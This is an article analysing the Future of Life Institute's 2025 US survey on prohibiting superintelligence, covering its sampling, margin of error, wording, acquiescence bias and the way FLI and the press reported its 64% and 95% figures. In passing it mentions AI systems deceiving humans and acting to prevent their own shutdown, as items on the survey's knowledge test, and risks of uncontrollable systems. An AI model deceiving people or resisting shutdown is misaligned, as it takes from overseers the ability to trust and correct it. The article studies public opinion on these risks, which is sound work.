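# The Future of Life Institute's 2025 US survey on prohibiting superintelligence

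## How the survey was made and what respondents were told

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation, founded in 2014, that works on the risks of advanced AI. In October 2025 it published a survey of 2,000 US adults about AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The headline finding was that 64% wanted such AI either never developed or not developed until it is proven safe and controllable. FLI describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. The news agency AFP, in The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), called it an NGO that "campaigns against the dangers of AI", which is more useful to know when reading its polls. In March 2023 FLI circulated an open letter asking for a six-month halt in training the most powerful AI models. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*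 (2025) noted that Silicon Valley did not heed the request.

The survey came out on 19 October 2025, three days before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In a single sentence, its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) both give the release date as 22 October 2025. The web page of the launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers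 and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), now shows 27 March 2026, which is not the launch date.

Public buy-in is one of the Statement's two conditions, so a poll measuring it is evidence about whether that condition is met. FLI had an obvious interest in the result.

The conditional form of the Statement immediately drew criticism. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, said he would have kept quiet about a text that simply read "we shouldn't do this ever". He was troubled by the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that the drafters had probably meant that part as a concession to people like Ball. The survey offered respondents a similar conditional answer, and those who chose it may also have meant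 different things by it.

### The pollster, the sample and the margin of error

FLI's pollster was Bryson Gillette, a consulting firm based in California and Washington, D.C. Bill Burton, a spokesperson for Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and first term, founded it in 2020. The firm sells public affairs, strategic communications, campaign work and advocacy alongside opinion research, and describes its staff as "passionate about helping clients win". None of this shows that the firm slanted the questionnaire, but readers have to judge the survey by its published method rather than rely on a reputation for neutrality, as they might with a university survey centre.

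*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Bryson Gillette slide report that FLI put on its website, describes the survey's method on one slide. The firm's research arm interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached them "via SMS and panel", which presumably means that some people received a text message with a link while others came from a pool of people who had signed up to take surveys. The firm then weighted the sample, counting some respondents more heavily than others, so that it would resemble the national population. It reports a margin of error of ±2.2 points at the 95% confidence level, and a larger one for subgroups.

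The 2.2 comes from the textbook formula:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 2000) = 1.96 × 0.0112 = 0.0219, or about 2.2 percentage points.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for a question that splits people evenly, when chance variation is largest. Dividing it by the number of interviews and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. For a result of 64%, the same calculation with 0.64 × 0.36 in place of 0.25 gives a margin of error of 2.1 points.

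The margin-of-error formula assumes a simple random sample, in which every adult in the country has the same chance of selection, everyone selected answers, and every answer counts equally. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, applies the same formula to 1,000 interviews in its guidance on reporting precision, but warns that these conditions rarely hold and that in many surveys, if not most, the classical margin is too small (AAPOR 2016). Weighting is one cause, because if a few respondents count for a great deal, the result depends on fewer people than the sample size suggests. A common correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + *v*²), where *v* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Bryson Gillette's figure matches the uncorrected formula exactly, so it appears not to account for the firm's weighting.

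How much weighting widens the margin of error depends on the weights, which neither FLI nor the firm has published. *AI Principles* (2026), a web-panel poll of 1,004 likely voters from February 2026, gives some idea of the effect. Its pollsters stated a margin of 4.7 points, about half as much again as the 3.1 points the simple formula gives for a sample of that size. The same ratio would raise FLI's margin from 2.2 points to roughly 3.3. That increase is small beside a figure of 64%, but it matters more for small groups. FLI's pollster sorted respondents by how much they knew about what AI can already do, and the lowest group made up 15% of the sample. If that is about 300 actual respondents, even the uncorrected margin is 5.7 points.

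The method slide also gives ±2.2 as the margin of error for "each individual sample", which is odd because that figure fits only the full sample of 2,000. If the text-message and panel respondents were two samples of 1,000, each would have a margin of ±3.1.

### Whether the respondents were "randomly selected"

The slide includes the sentence "All respondents were randomly selected." For the panel part of the sample, this is probably true only in a narrow sense.

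Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010), in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, describe how most such panels work. A company advertises through website banners, email and post, usually with an offer of payment. People who like the offer register and fill in a profile. When a client orders a survey, the company picks members from the pool, often so that the mix of ages, sexes and regions matches the census, and invites them. Chance can enter at that last step, but the people in the pool put themselves there. Even a panel of three million, by the task force's estimate, held only about 2% of adult American internet users. It advised researchers to avoid volunteer panels when they want accurate figures for a whole population. (One member, Doug Rivers of Stanford, disagreed with the conclusions and had his name taken off.)

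In a probability sample, each person has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. That chance is unknown when people volunteer, so the margin of error "does not apply to opt-in online surveys and other non-probability based polls", according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023).

Bryson Gillette may still have selected respondents at random. A few panels recruit by randomly drawing home addresses or telephone numbers, and the firm might have used one. Texting randomly chosen phone numbers is also random selection, although the people who answer a stranger's text are unlikely to be typical. The report names neither the panel nor the source of the phone numbers. One of its tables gives percentages "of voters", although the survey is supposed to cover all adults. That could be a slip by a firm used to campaign work, or a sign that some of the phone numbers came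 from voter files, which leave out people who are not registered.

Random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012), AAPOR conceded that probability polls have high non-participation and need adjustments that may fail. Such polls have still been more accurate in tests. In *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* (2023), Pew Research Center compared both kinds of online sample with reliable outside figures and found an average error of 5.8 points for opt-in samples and 2.6 for panels recruited at random. An error of 5.8 points would still leave 64% a majority. But there is no outside figure for attitudes to superhuman AI, so nobody can say whether this survey's error was of that size.

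Since Pew's tests, concern has also grown that some respondents aren't people. In a talk to AAPOR's 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer cited a study of several panels that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases, and in 41% in one panel (Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*). He also described a British survey on church attendance in which the polling company YouGov later found enough fraudulent respondents to shift the key result by a few points. The client had relied on YouGov's assurances about its checks. Bryson Gillette's method slide has no information on attention checks, duplicate entries or bots, though the firm may well have run such checks.

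### The descriptions respondents read

Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of advanced AI before rating the benefits and risks. The pollster reproduces both texts. Their wording matters because they were probably the first account of the subject that many respondents had read.

The first text described Expert-level AI as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals independently and "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". It gave seven examples, including running a scientific project from start to finish, diagnosing patients as well as a specialist, managing corporate strategy, drafting binding contracts and teaching university courses. Respondents then read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among others, were working on such systems.

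Superhuman AI came next, defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This is close to the wording in the Statement's preamble, and somewhat stronger than the press release, where superintelligence need only outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The six examples were:

- scientific discoveries far beyond human reach
- new technologies in several fields
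- strategic planning that can "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations", as in running a large business or a military campaign
- self-improvement and the design of better AI systems
- solutions to centuries-old problems in mathematics and philosophy
- coordination of complex global systems such as shipping.

Most of these sound attractive and would, if anything, have made people more willing to see the technology built. Two would have made them less willing, because an AI that outmaneuvers human organizations in a military campaign is alarming, and so, for some readers, is one that improves itself. Naming the companies could have had either effect. It shows that the question is a practical one, but it also gives anyone who distrusts Meta or OpenAI a reason for caution unrelated to the technology.

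In the sentence most open to objection, respondents read that "many AI researchers" believe the move from Expert-level to Superhuman AI "could happen rapidly", and "potentially within months or even weeks", because the systems could speed up their own improvement. The wording is hedged, and many researchers do take the possibility seriously, but the survey gave no source for "many" and did not mention researchers who expect slower progress. The sentence probably pushed people towards waiting, because a change that takes weeks leaves no time to correct mistakes, which is a strong argument for settling safety beforehand. However, Bryson Gillette reports that few respondents thought Expert-level AI would quickly lead to Superhuman AI, which suggests the sentence had a limited effect.

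Both texts ended with the views of proponents and critics. For Expert-level AI, respondents read that proponents expected "many benefits" while critics warned of "significant risks". For Superhuman AI, these became "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". This seems balanced, and presenting only one side would have been much worse, but the critics' view comes last both times. Someone who has just learned that a technology is controversial, with huge stakes on both sides, may also find "only once it is safe" the natural compromise, because it concedes something to each side and can be chosen without deciding which is right.

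These judgements about direction are inferences. Settling them would require a split test, in which random halves of a sample read different versions and the pollster compares the answers. FLI published no such test for these texts.

There is still a good case for describing the technology to respondents. Public First, a polling company, found that 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI labs were trying to build superintelligence, and in FLI's own survey 44% had used AI tools minimally or never. Without a description, some people asked about "superhuman AI" would think of a better chatbot and others of a film robot, so the percentages would combine answers to different questions. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, from the research organisation Sentience Institute, explains that its survey supplied no definitions and relied on people's own understanding, to create a baseline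 for later surveys. That method records what the public thinks now, however vague, while FLI's percentages are best read as what people think after a short briefing that FLI's own side approved.

### What FLI and the pollster disclosed

At the time of the survey, AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* of April 2021 set out what pollsters should release with their results. AAPOR regards the standards as binding on all public opinion researchers, including non-members, and holds the client responsible for disclosure when the client publishes the results. The table compares some of the requirements with what FLI and Bryson Gillette released.

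| AAPOR asks for | FLI and Bryson Gillette published |
|---|---|
| Exact wording, and any earlier text likely to influence answers | Both descriptions in full; some questions in full, others only as chart headings |
| A statement of whether the sample is a probability sample | "Randomly selected", with no source for the sample |
| The sample size for each mode | The total of 2,000 only |
| The variables used in weighting, and their sources | A statement that the firm weighted the data |
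| Checks on data quality | Nothing |

The Future of Life Institute's website summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), links to the slide report but does not provide a questionnaire or full set of tables. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published more detail about an earlier AI survey. Its *Topline questionnaire* gives the text as respondents saw it, with weighted and unweighted percentages and raw counts. The *AI Principles* pollsters also printed their questions in numbered order and listed their weighting variables: gender, race, education, birth year and 2024 presidential vote, plus whether people had passed attention checks.

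The most serious gap is that the report omits the order of the questions. Respondents rated six benefits and six risks of Superhuman AI, and the risks included systems that become impossible to control and the potential extinction of humanity. They may have answered the question behind the 64% just after rating these risks, or earlier, with only the description to go on. The slides show the ratings first, but they may not follow the order of the questionnaire. The report also omits the wording of the question behind the 64%. The chart has only the heading "Opinion on how advanced AI should be developed", so a reader cannot tell how the pollster introduced the choice.

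Outsiders need the weighting variables to judge whether the sample had the right share of, say, people without a degree, and whether the firm adjusted for past vote. They also need separate figures for text and panel respondents to check whether the two groups agreed, which would have been an easy and informative test. Breakdowns are available for only some questions. For the 64%, the report gives percentages by level of AI knowledge, but on party it gives only the make-up of each camp. For example, it gives Republicans as 47% of those who favour development under normal business conditions or faster, but not the share of Republicans who hold that view.

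Some of this may be available on request, because AAPOR expects pollsters to answer such questions. AAPOR has since tightened its rules. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), amended in June 2026, requires a pollster with a non-probability sample either to explain in detail how it calculated its precision or to state that it gives no such measure and what that may mean for the results. The 2021 rules already required the explanation, so if FLI's survey used an ordinary volunteer panel, reporting "±2.2%" with no explanation would have fallen short of those rules too.

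## What respondents answered

The 64% combines two answers to one question. Of all respondents, 30% said that nobody should ever develop Superhuman AI, and another 34% said that development should go ahead only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Transformer, a news outlet whose publisher receives donations from FLI, reported that split in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bryson Gillette labelled both groups "not bought in". People who wanted development through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible, were "bought in", and those whose answer fell in between were "ambiguous". Respondents answered the same question about Expert-level AI.

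| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| **Not bought in (sum of the two above)** | **57%** | **64%** |
| **Ambiguous** | **22%** | **16%** |
| **Bought in** | **17%** | **16%** |
| Part of the bought-in group: as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The three camps add up to 96% for each technology, and the other 4% were presumably unsure.

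Most respondents therefore opposed building Superhuman AI now, but fewer than half wanted a permanent ban. The 34% would accept the technology given enough proof, though they may disagree about how much is enough.

The share of adults not bought in is only 7 points higher for Superhuman AI than for Expert-level AI, but the share saying "never" is 13 points higher. Most people who objected to Superhuman AI also objected to Expert-level AI. Bryson Gillette reports that 18% of those not bought in on Superhuman AI, or about 12% of all adults, were ambiguous or bought in on Expert-level AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* covers only the more powerful kind, so the caution in this survey extends beyond the prohibition FLI sought.

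The slide report contradicts itself about Expert-level AI. Its executive summary puts the bought-in group at "just under 1-in-10" adults, and later slides put it at 17%. The higher figure is probably right, because the breakdown by AI knowledge averages out to 17%. (The not-bought-in share also appears as 56% on one slide and 57% on another, which may only be rounding.)

### The other 64%

A separate question also produced a figure of 64%, which is easy to confuse with the first. The pollster listed several approaches to developing advanced AI and asked people how strongly they supported or opposed each. According to the Future of Life Institute, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe.

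The two 64% figures match by coincidence. The headline question was about Superhuman AI and allowed one answer, while the pause item was about advanced AI in general and was on a list where respondents could support every item. The two groups may also overlap only partly, with as few as 28% of adults in both (64 + 64 − 100).

"Slow, heavily regulated" development was the most popular approach, with 73% in favour and 12% against. About as many people wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Regulation like that of software came third, ahead of the pause, so roughly two-thirds of adults must have supported it. It is odd that both models were so popular, since a new drug needs a regulator's approval before it goes on sale and most software does not. At least 37% of adults supported both slow development and an immediate pause. These are easier to reconcile,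 because a person could want the pause first and slow development afterwards.

Unrestricted development is much harder to reconcile with the rest of the list. The pollster named the groups most likely to support it:

- 52% of people working in AI or machine learning
- 46% of those who rated their own AI knowledge as advanced or expert
- 39% of tech workers, of daily AI users, and of people with low scores on the pollster's test of AI knowledge.

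Heavy regulation was still the most popular approach among the AI workers. At least 52% of them must have supported it, so some backed both heavy regulation and no restrictions at all. An immediate pause ranked second among the low scorers.

Support for unrestricted development was much lower in the headline question, where respondents had to pick one answer. Only 23% of low scorers supported superhuman AI there, and that figure includes those content with business as usual. So at least 16% of low scorers supported unrestricted development on the list but did not choose even business as usual in the headline question.

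### Acquiescence

The most likely explanation is acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question proposes. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) attributes it to respondents who have no opinion or find the question confusing. A list of policies for a technology that many respondents had only just read about could easily prompt such answers.

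Political scientists have measured the effect by asking the same question in opposite ways. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts randomly showed people, for example, either the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump or the claim that he did not. On most questions, measured belief was higher when people expressed it by agreeing with a statement than when they expressed it by disagreeing with the opposite statement. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated the experiment in August 2025 for *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*. The gap between the two versions was about 12 points on the online platform Hill and Roberts had used, down from 15 in the original study, and about 5 points on a better panel.

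Hill and Roberts correct for the bias by assuming that it pushes the two versions equally far in opposite directions. On that assumption, the bias inflates the result of any one question by half the gap, or about 2 to 7 points. Applied to FLI's list, this correction would lower support for an immediate pause from 64% to about 57–62%, and support for heavy regulation, originally 73%, would remain a large majority. This is a rough guide at best, because true-or-false questions about political rumours differ from questions about policy.

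The headline 64% is less exposed to this problem, because none of the answers to that question amounts to saying yes. But the order of the answers could have affected it. Mercer (2026) notes in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that inattentive people in online surveys tend to pick options near the top of the list, and Bryson Gillette has not reported whether it varied the order. Purely random clicking would probably have lowered the 64%, because only two of the answers counted toward it.

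FLI uses the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" as its measure of support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", which is the lowest figure it could have chosen. "Normal business processes" also fairly describes how companies were developing AI in 2025, and including the people who chose that answer raises the figure to 16% or 17%, still a small minority.

The 52% figure for AI workers warrants more caution than any other number here. The pollster did not publish the size of this group. If it had 100 members (5% of the sample), the margin of error would be about 10 points even with perfect random sampling. Some members may not work in AI. Mercer, a methodologist at Pew, surveyed 11,114 people from volunteer panels and found that 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. People who make such false claims also tend to say yes to everything. Cruz and colleagues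 found that, on the poorer platform, people claiming postgraduate degrees were the most likely to agree with statements regardless of content. The pattern vanished on the better panel, so they attributed it to inattentive and fraudulent answers. The self-declared AI workers want both heavy regulation and no restrictions, which looks rather similar, but nobody outside the firm can check whether the cause is the same.

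### Reasons, expectations and who should decide

Respondents rated possible benefits as reasons to develop each technology and possible risks as reasons not to. For Superhuman AI, 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% said the same of creating abundance. Expanding human capabilities and consciousness ranked lowest of the six benefits, at 53%. Among the risks, 66% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% said the same of systems becoming impossible to control. At least 33% of respondents must therefore have thought that solving scientific challenges was a good reason to develop Superhuman AI and also that potential extinction was a good reason not to.

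The six risks of superintelligence all scored between 61% and 66%, and the six risks of Expert-level AI scored between 59% and 64%. Mass unemployment from superintelligence, at 61%, was within 5 points of human extinction. The scores are so close that many people were probably expressing general unease about AI rather than weighing each danger separately, so the ranking of the risks means little. Scores for the benefits of Expert-level AI varied much more, from 83% for curing diseases to 57% for new institutions for cooperation.

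The scale for the risks was also confusing. It ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and 23% of respondents placed extinction on the "bad" side. Some may have thought extinction was a bad reason not to develop the technology, perhaps because they found it far-fetched. Others may have meant that extinction would be bad, and if so, the survey understates how many people see it as a reason to stop. This is a guess from the scale's wording, but the "bad" share was 20% to 25% for every risk, compared with 8% to 17% for the benefits of Expert-level AI, where the scale was easier to read.

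FLI reports that 49% of respondents expected Expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected Superhuman AI within five. Most respondents (67%) thought someone would develop Superhuman AI, while 23% thought government action or technical obstacles would prevent it. About half expected companies to develop Expert-level AI quickly with minimal safeguards.

Two-thirds of respondents put the chance of "significant harm to humanity" at 61% or more if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. Because the question assumes proper safeguards are missing, a person who thinks AI is fairly safe as currently built could still give a high number.

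International scientific organisations came first when respondents were asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national regulators a close second. Independent scientific organisations came third, and the companies building the technology came fourth for both kinds of AI. Respondents who scored low on the knowledge test put the companies first. One in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and the share was higher among Republican women (31%) and people who had never used AI (35%).

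### Age, sex, party and work

Most of the published breakdowns give the make-up of each camp, so they need some conversion. Women were 55% of the people not bought in on Superhuman AI and 34% of those bought in. If women made up 51% of the weighted sample, roughly their share of US adults, then about 69% of women and 59% of men were not bought in:

- women: 0.64 × 0.55 / 0.51 = 0.69
- men: 0.64 × 0.45 / 0.49 = 0.59.

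By the same calculation, about 11% of women and 22% of men favoured normal or faster development. Most men still wanted to wait before building superintelligence or never build it.

The camps also differed in age. People aged 55 and over made up 45% of the not-bought-in camp, while people under 35 made up 39% of the bought-in camp. About 22% of the bought-in camp worked in tech, and 42% used AI tools every day.

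Slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Democrats and Republicans, while independents slightly preferred pharmaceutical-style regulation. The bought-in group leaned Republican and the ambiguous group leaned Democratic (44%), but the people not bought in were politically similar to adults as a whole. An immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for women, people without a degree and households earning under $50,000, but not for men, graduates or higher-income households.

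### Whether knowledge brings caution

Bryson Gillette concluded that the more people know about current AI, the more they support strong regulation. It based this on an "AI capabilities score", for which respondents said whether AI could already do each of 16 tasks, would be able to later, or never would. The firm counted 12 or more correct answers as high knowledge (24% of the sample), 8 to 11 as moderate (61%) and 7 or fewer as low (15%).

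| Score | Superhuman AI: not bought in | Superhuman AI: bought in | Expert-level AI: not bought in | Expert-level AI: bought in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72% | 13% | 71% (probably a misprint) | 18% |
| Moderate | 64% | 15% | 58% | 16% |
| Low | 49% | 23% | 45% | 21% |

The pattern is clear for Superhuman AI. For Expert-level AI, the high scorers' figures cannot all be right, because they add up to 109%: 71% not bought in, 20% ambiguous and 18% bought in. The first figure is probably 61%, which would bring the sum to 99% and the average of the three knowledge groups to 57%, matching the published total. With 71%, the average is 59%. If 61% is correct, high scorers were hardly more cautious about Expert-level AI than moderate scorers were.

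The score also has a flaw that affects both technologies. The pollster gave one point for answering that AI can already deceive humans and another for answering that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Just under half of respondents earned the first point, and fewer earned the second. People who believe these things have an obvious reason to want AI held back, and the two points can lift them from a moderate score of 10 to a high score of 12. Part of the link between knowledge and caution may therefore be built into the score. This is an inference from the slide report's description of the items, and two items out of 16 are unlikely to account for a 23-point gap on their own.

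Age probably accounts for some of the rest. Among high scorers, 47% were 55 or over, while 36% of low scorers were under 35. Older people were more cautious overall, and the report doesn't compare high and low scorers of the same age.

Low scorers were also less emphatic about nearly everything. Among them, 68% called curing diseases a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers, and 48% called extinction a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI, compared with 79% of high scorers. People who know little may hold weaker opinions, but people who don't read the questions would produce similar results. The low group was young and 23% Hispanic, and Mercer found that careless or dishonest respondents in volunteer panels disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In the survey Mercer studied, 13% of people who said they were Hispanic answered yes to at least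 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with 7% overall. If FLI's sample contained such respondents, many of them probably ended up among the low scorers, and the low group's openness to AI would partly reflect careless answering.

People's ratings of their own knowledge show the opposite pattern. Of those not bought in on Superhuman AI, 55% said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding, and 27% had never used an AI tool. Of those bought in, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge. Bryson Gillette acknowledges that frequent users, tech workers and self-described experts tended to answer like the low scorers. A test is normally a better measure than self-description, because people overrate themselves, but this test gives points for believing in two of the dangers. FLI could check how much this matters by rescoring respondents on the other 14 items and comparing people of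 similar age.

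## How the results were presented and reported

The Future of Life Institute summarised the whole survey on a web page on 19 October 2025, then used the results to promote the *Statement on Superintelligence* in Hardin's press release of 22 October. The description of the 64% changed between the two.

| Where | Condition for developing the technology | People who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Pollster's slides | "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" | Mentioned |
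| FLI web page, highlights | "until it is proven safe and controllable" | Mentioned |
| FLI web page, main text | "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable" | Mentioned, but after the figure |
| Press release | Same as the main text | Counted but not mentioned |

"Scientific agreement" closely resembles the first condition in the Statement. The answer, as Bryson Gillette reports it, doesn't specify who does the confirming. Some respondents may have had scientists in mind, and others a government regulator. Low scorers on the knowledge test put the AI companies first when asked who should decide about development. Some might therefore have accepted a company's own tests, which would fall far short of what the Statement demands.

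"Proven" is also stricter than "confirming". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi and signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, "not until it is proven safe" means "never", while a looser confirmation might be possible.

Leaving out "never" did not inflate the 64%, because anyone who thinks superintelligence should never be built also thinks it should not be built before scientists agree. But it hid that nearly half of the 64% would still object after scientists had agreed. The omission is odd because this finding would have supported the campaign against superintelligence.

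The press release also used an answer about what should happen to support a claim about what the law should be. Its headline combines the call for a prohibition with the words "as Poll Shows Americans Don't Want It". The survey question was about how the technology should be developed, and a person can want companies to hold back without wanting the government to force them. One of the pollster's slides describes people who were not bought in as "more likely to believe Superhuman AI should be prohibited", but gives no percentage. The slide may just be referring to the "never" answer. If it refers to a separate question, the result would be better evidence for the Statement than the 64% is, and FLI should publish it.

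The press release's claim that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in is better supported. In the survey, 16% of respondents were bought in, or 32% if everyone in the ambiguous group is included. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, went further in the same release, saying that FLI had asked "humanity" and that "they think it's unacceptable", although the survey covered only 2,000 Americans. The web page had ended more mildly, with a "clear mandate" for policymakers and companies to "advance cautiously and responsibly".

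### "95% of Americans"

Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a professor at MIT, said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He did not explain the figure, but it is almost certainly everyone except the 5% who wanted Superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible. The 95% then consists of:

- 30% who would never develop it
- 34% who would develop it only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable
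- 16% whose answers the pollster classed as ambiguous
- about 11% who favoured normal business processes
- about 4% who were presumably unsure.

Almost a third of the 95% therefore falls outside the 64%. The people who favoured normal business processes are the hardest to count as opponents of a race, since normal business includes competition and FLI describes the leading companies as "racing". Without them and the people who were unsure, the figure is 80%, which still assumes everyone in the ambiguous group opposes a race.

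Tegmark's claim is fair if "race" means developing superintelligence as quickly as possible, since 95% of respondents did not choose that answer. It is misleading if people take it to mean opposition to superintelligence itself, an easy mistake because his sentence goes on to say that experts "want to ban it".

Tegmark has since repeated the figure. He used it twice in a debate hosted by Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, where he also made the more defensible claim that most people don't want an "uncontrolled race". The Blaze quotes him as saying that "less than 5%" of Americans want a race, although the survey's figure was 5%. His 2025 talk at a technology conference in Lisbon was titled "The 95% AI". According to the organiser's summary (Web Summit, *The 95% AI*), 95% of Americans favour AI tools that solve problems over superintelligence that could make people obsolete. Neither FLI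 nor its pollster has published a question offering that choice, but the summary is AI-generated, so the error may not be Tegmark's.

The press release also gives the 5% as the share of Americans who support "unregulated development", but speed and regulation are different things. Among the low scorers, who were 15% of respondents, 39% supported unrestricted development on the survey's list of approaches. They alone make up nearly 6% of all respondents, so the true share could be well above 5%, even allowing for acquiescence.

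### News coverage

Some of the coverage left the survey out. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), a long Associated Press article about the Statement, did not mention a poll. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* referred to "polls indicating broad public skepticism" but gave no figures, sponsor or pollster. Even the Future of Life Institute's own October newsletter, which listed CNBC, CBS, The Guardian and The Washington Post among the outlets covering the Statement, cited a different poll, about oversight of AI companies.

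Other articles did give figures, including Nolan's (2025) *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* in Fortune, Harrison Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* in Futurism, and Shapiro's *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* in AiNews. TIME, Transformer and Mowshowitz also reported the results, as did the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. None of these reports named Bryson Gillette, gave the number of people interviewed or quoted the question.

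| Source | Attributed the poll to FLI | How it described the 64% | Mentioned "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | Yes | Not until "provably safe and controllable" | No |
| TIME | By implication | Not until "provably safe and controllable" | No |
| Harrison Dupré | Yes | Not until proven "safe or controllable" | No |
| Transformer | By implication | Split into 30% and 34% | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | By implication | Not created, "at least until" proven safe and controllable | By implication |
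| Mowshowitz | Yes | "Agreement" with the Statement | No |
| Shapiro | Yes | Support for an "immediate pause" | No |

Transformer, the outlet that disclosed FLI's donations to its publisher, gave the most accurate account of the 64%. Only TIME correctly described the 5% as people who wanted superintelligence developed as quickly as possible. Nolan repeated Tegmark's 95% without examining it. Fortune and TIME both used the phrase "provably safe and controllable", so FLI may have supplied it to journalists. Futurism wrote "or" instead of "and", which weakens the condition because a controllable system could still be unsafe in the wrong hands.

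Only Shapiro's article confused the two 64% results. It reported the result for an immediate pause, which it described first correctly as a pause on advanced AI and then wrongly as a pause on expert-level AI, and it left out the headline finding about superhuman AI. Under FLI's polling, it also listed two figures on AI in daily life that match no question in the pollster's report. According to an editor's note, ChatGPT helped with the research and writing.

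Nolan and Mowshowitz mistakenly treated the poll as a measure of support for the Statement itself. Nolan wrote that the public "generally agreed" with the call for a moratorium, and Mowshowitz that there was "64% agreement on this", meaning the Statement. But the interviews ended on 5 October, more than two weeks before FLI released the Statement, and the pollster's report does not show that respondents were asked about its text. The Center for AI Safety wrongly treated the poll as confirmation that opinions "are changing". One survey cannot show a change, and FLI believed that this was the first large public survey of its kind.

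### What public agreement can support

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that the Statement named no means of enforcement. By Mowshowitz's account, Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. Without global coordination, Ball reasoned, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but coordination might create a world body with almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed this view and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

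The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully declare a goal before they know how to reach it. He argued that once everyone knows the goal is widely shared, specialists can work out specific plans. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. Mowshowitz accepted this but did not think it affected the principle.

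In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball argued that superintelligence was hard to define, and that a law against it might also forbid a system that was better than any person at mathematics, law and programming but posed no danger. He also said that researchers would have to build much of a dangerous system to find out whether it was safe, so a ban would leave that work to an officially approved monopoly. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that their systems were safe enough, as drug makers do. Ball said this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and feared that people whose jobs were at risk would use it to block useful technology. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, but still wanted at least a light requirement that companies show their systems would not overthrow the government.

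Tegmark said the Statement was deliberately vague because it was meant to create the political will for others to write a law. He told O'Brien that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. Aguirre told TIME that people already held these beliefs but did not feel free to state them. A poll can help such a campaign by showing people that others agree with them.

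None of these people were criticising the survey, but their arguments help in judging what it can support. Respondents gave their view on whether and when companies should build superhuman AI. The published results don't show what they would think of a ban that needed an international enforcement body, was ignored by other countries, or delayed new medicines. These drawbacks could change some minds, since two-thirds of respondents saw solving major scientific challenges as a good reason to build the technology. The 64% is therefore reasonable evidence of the kind of shared goal Alexander described, but weak evidence of support for any particular law.

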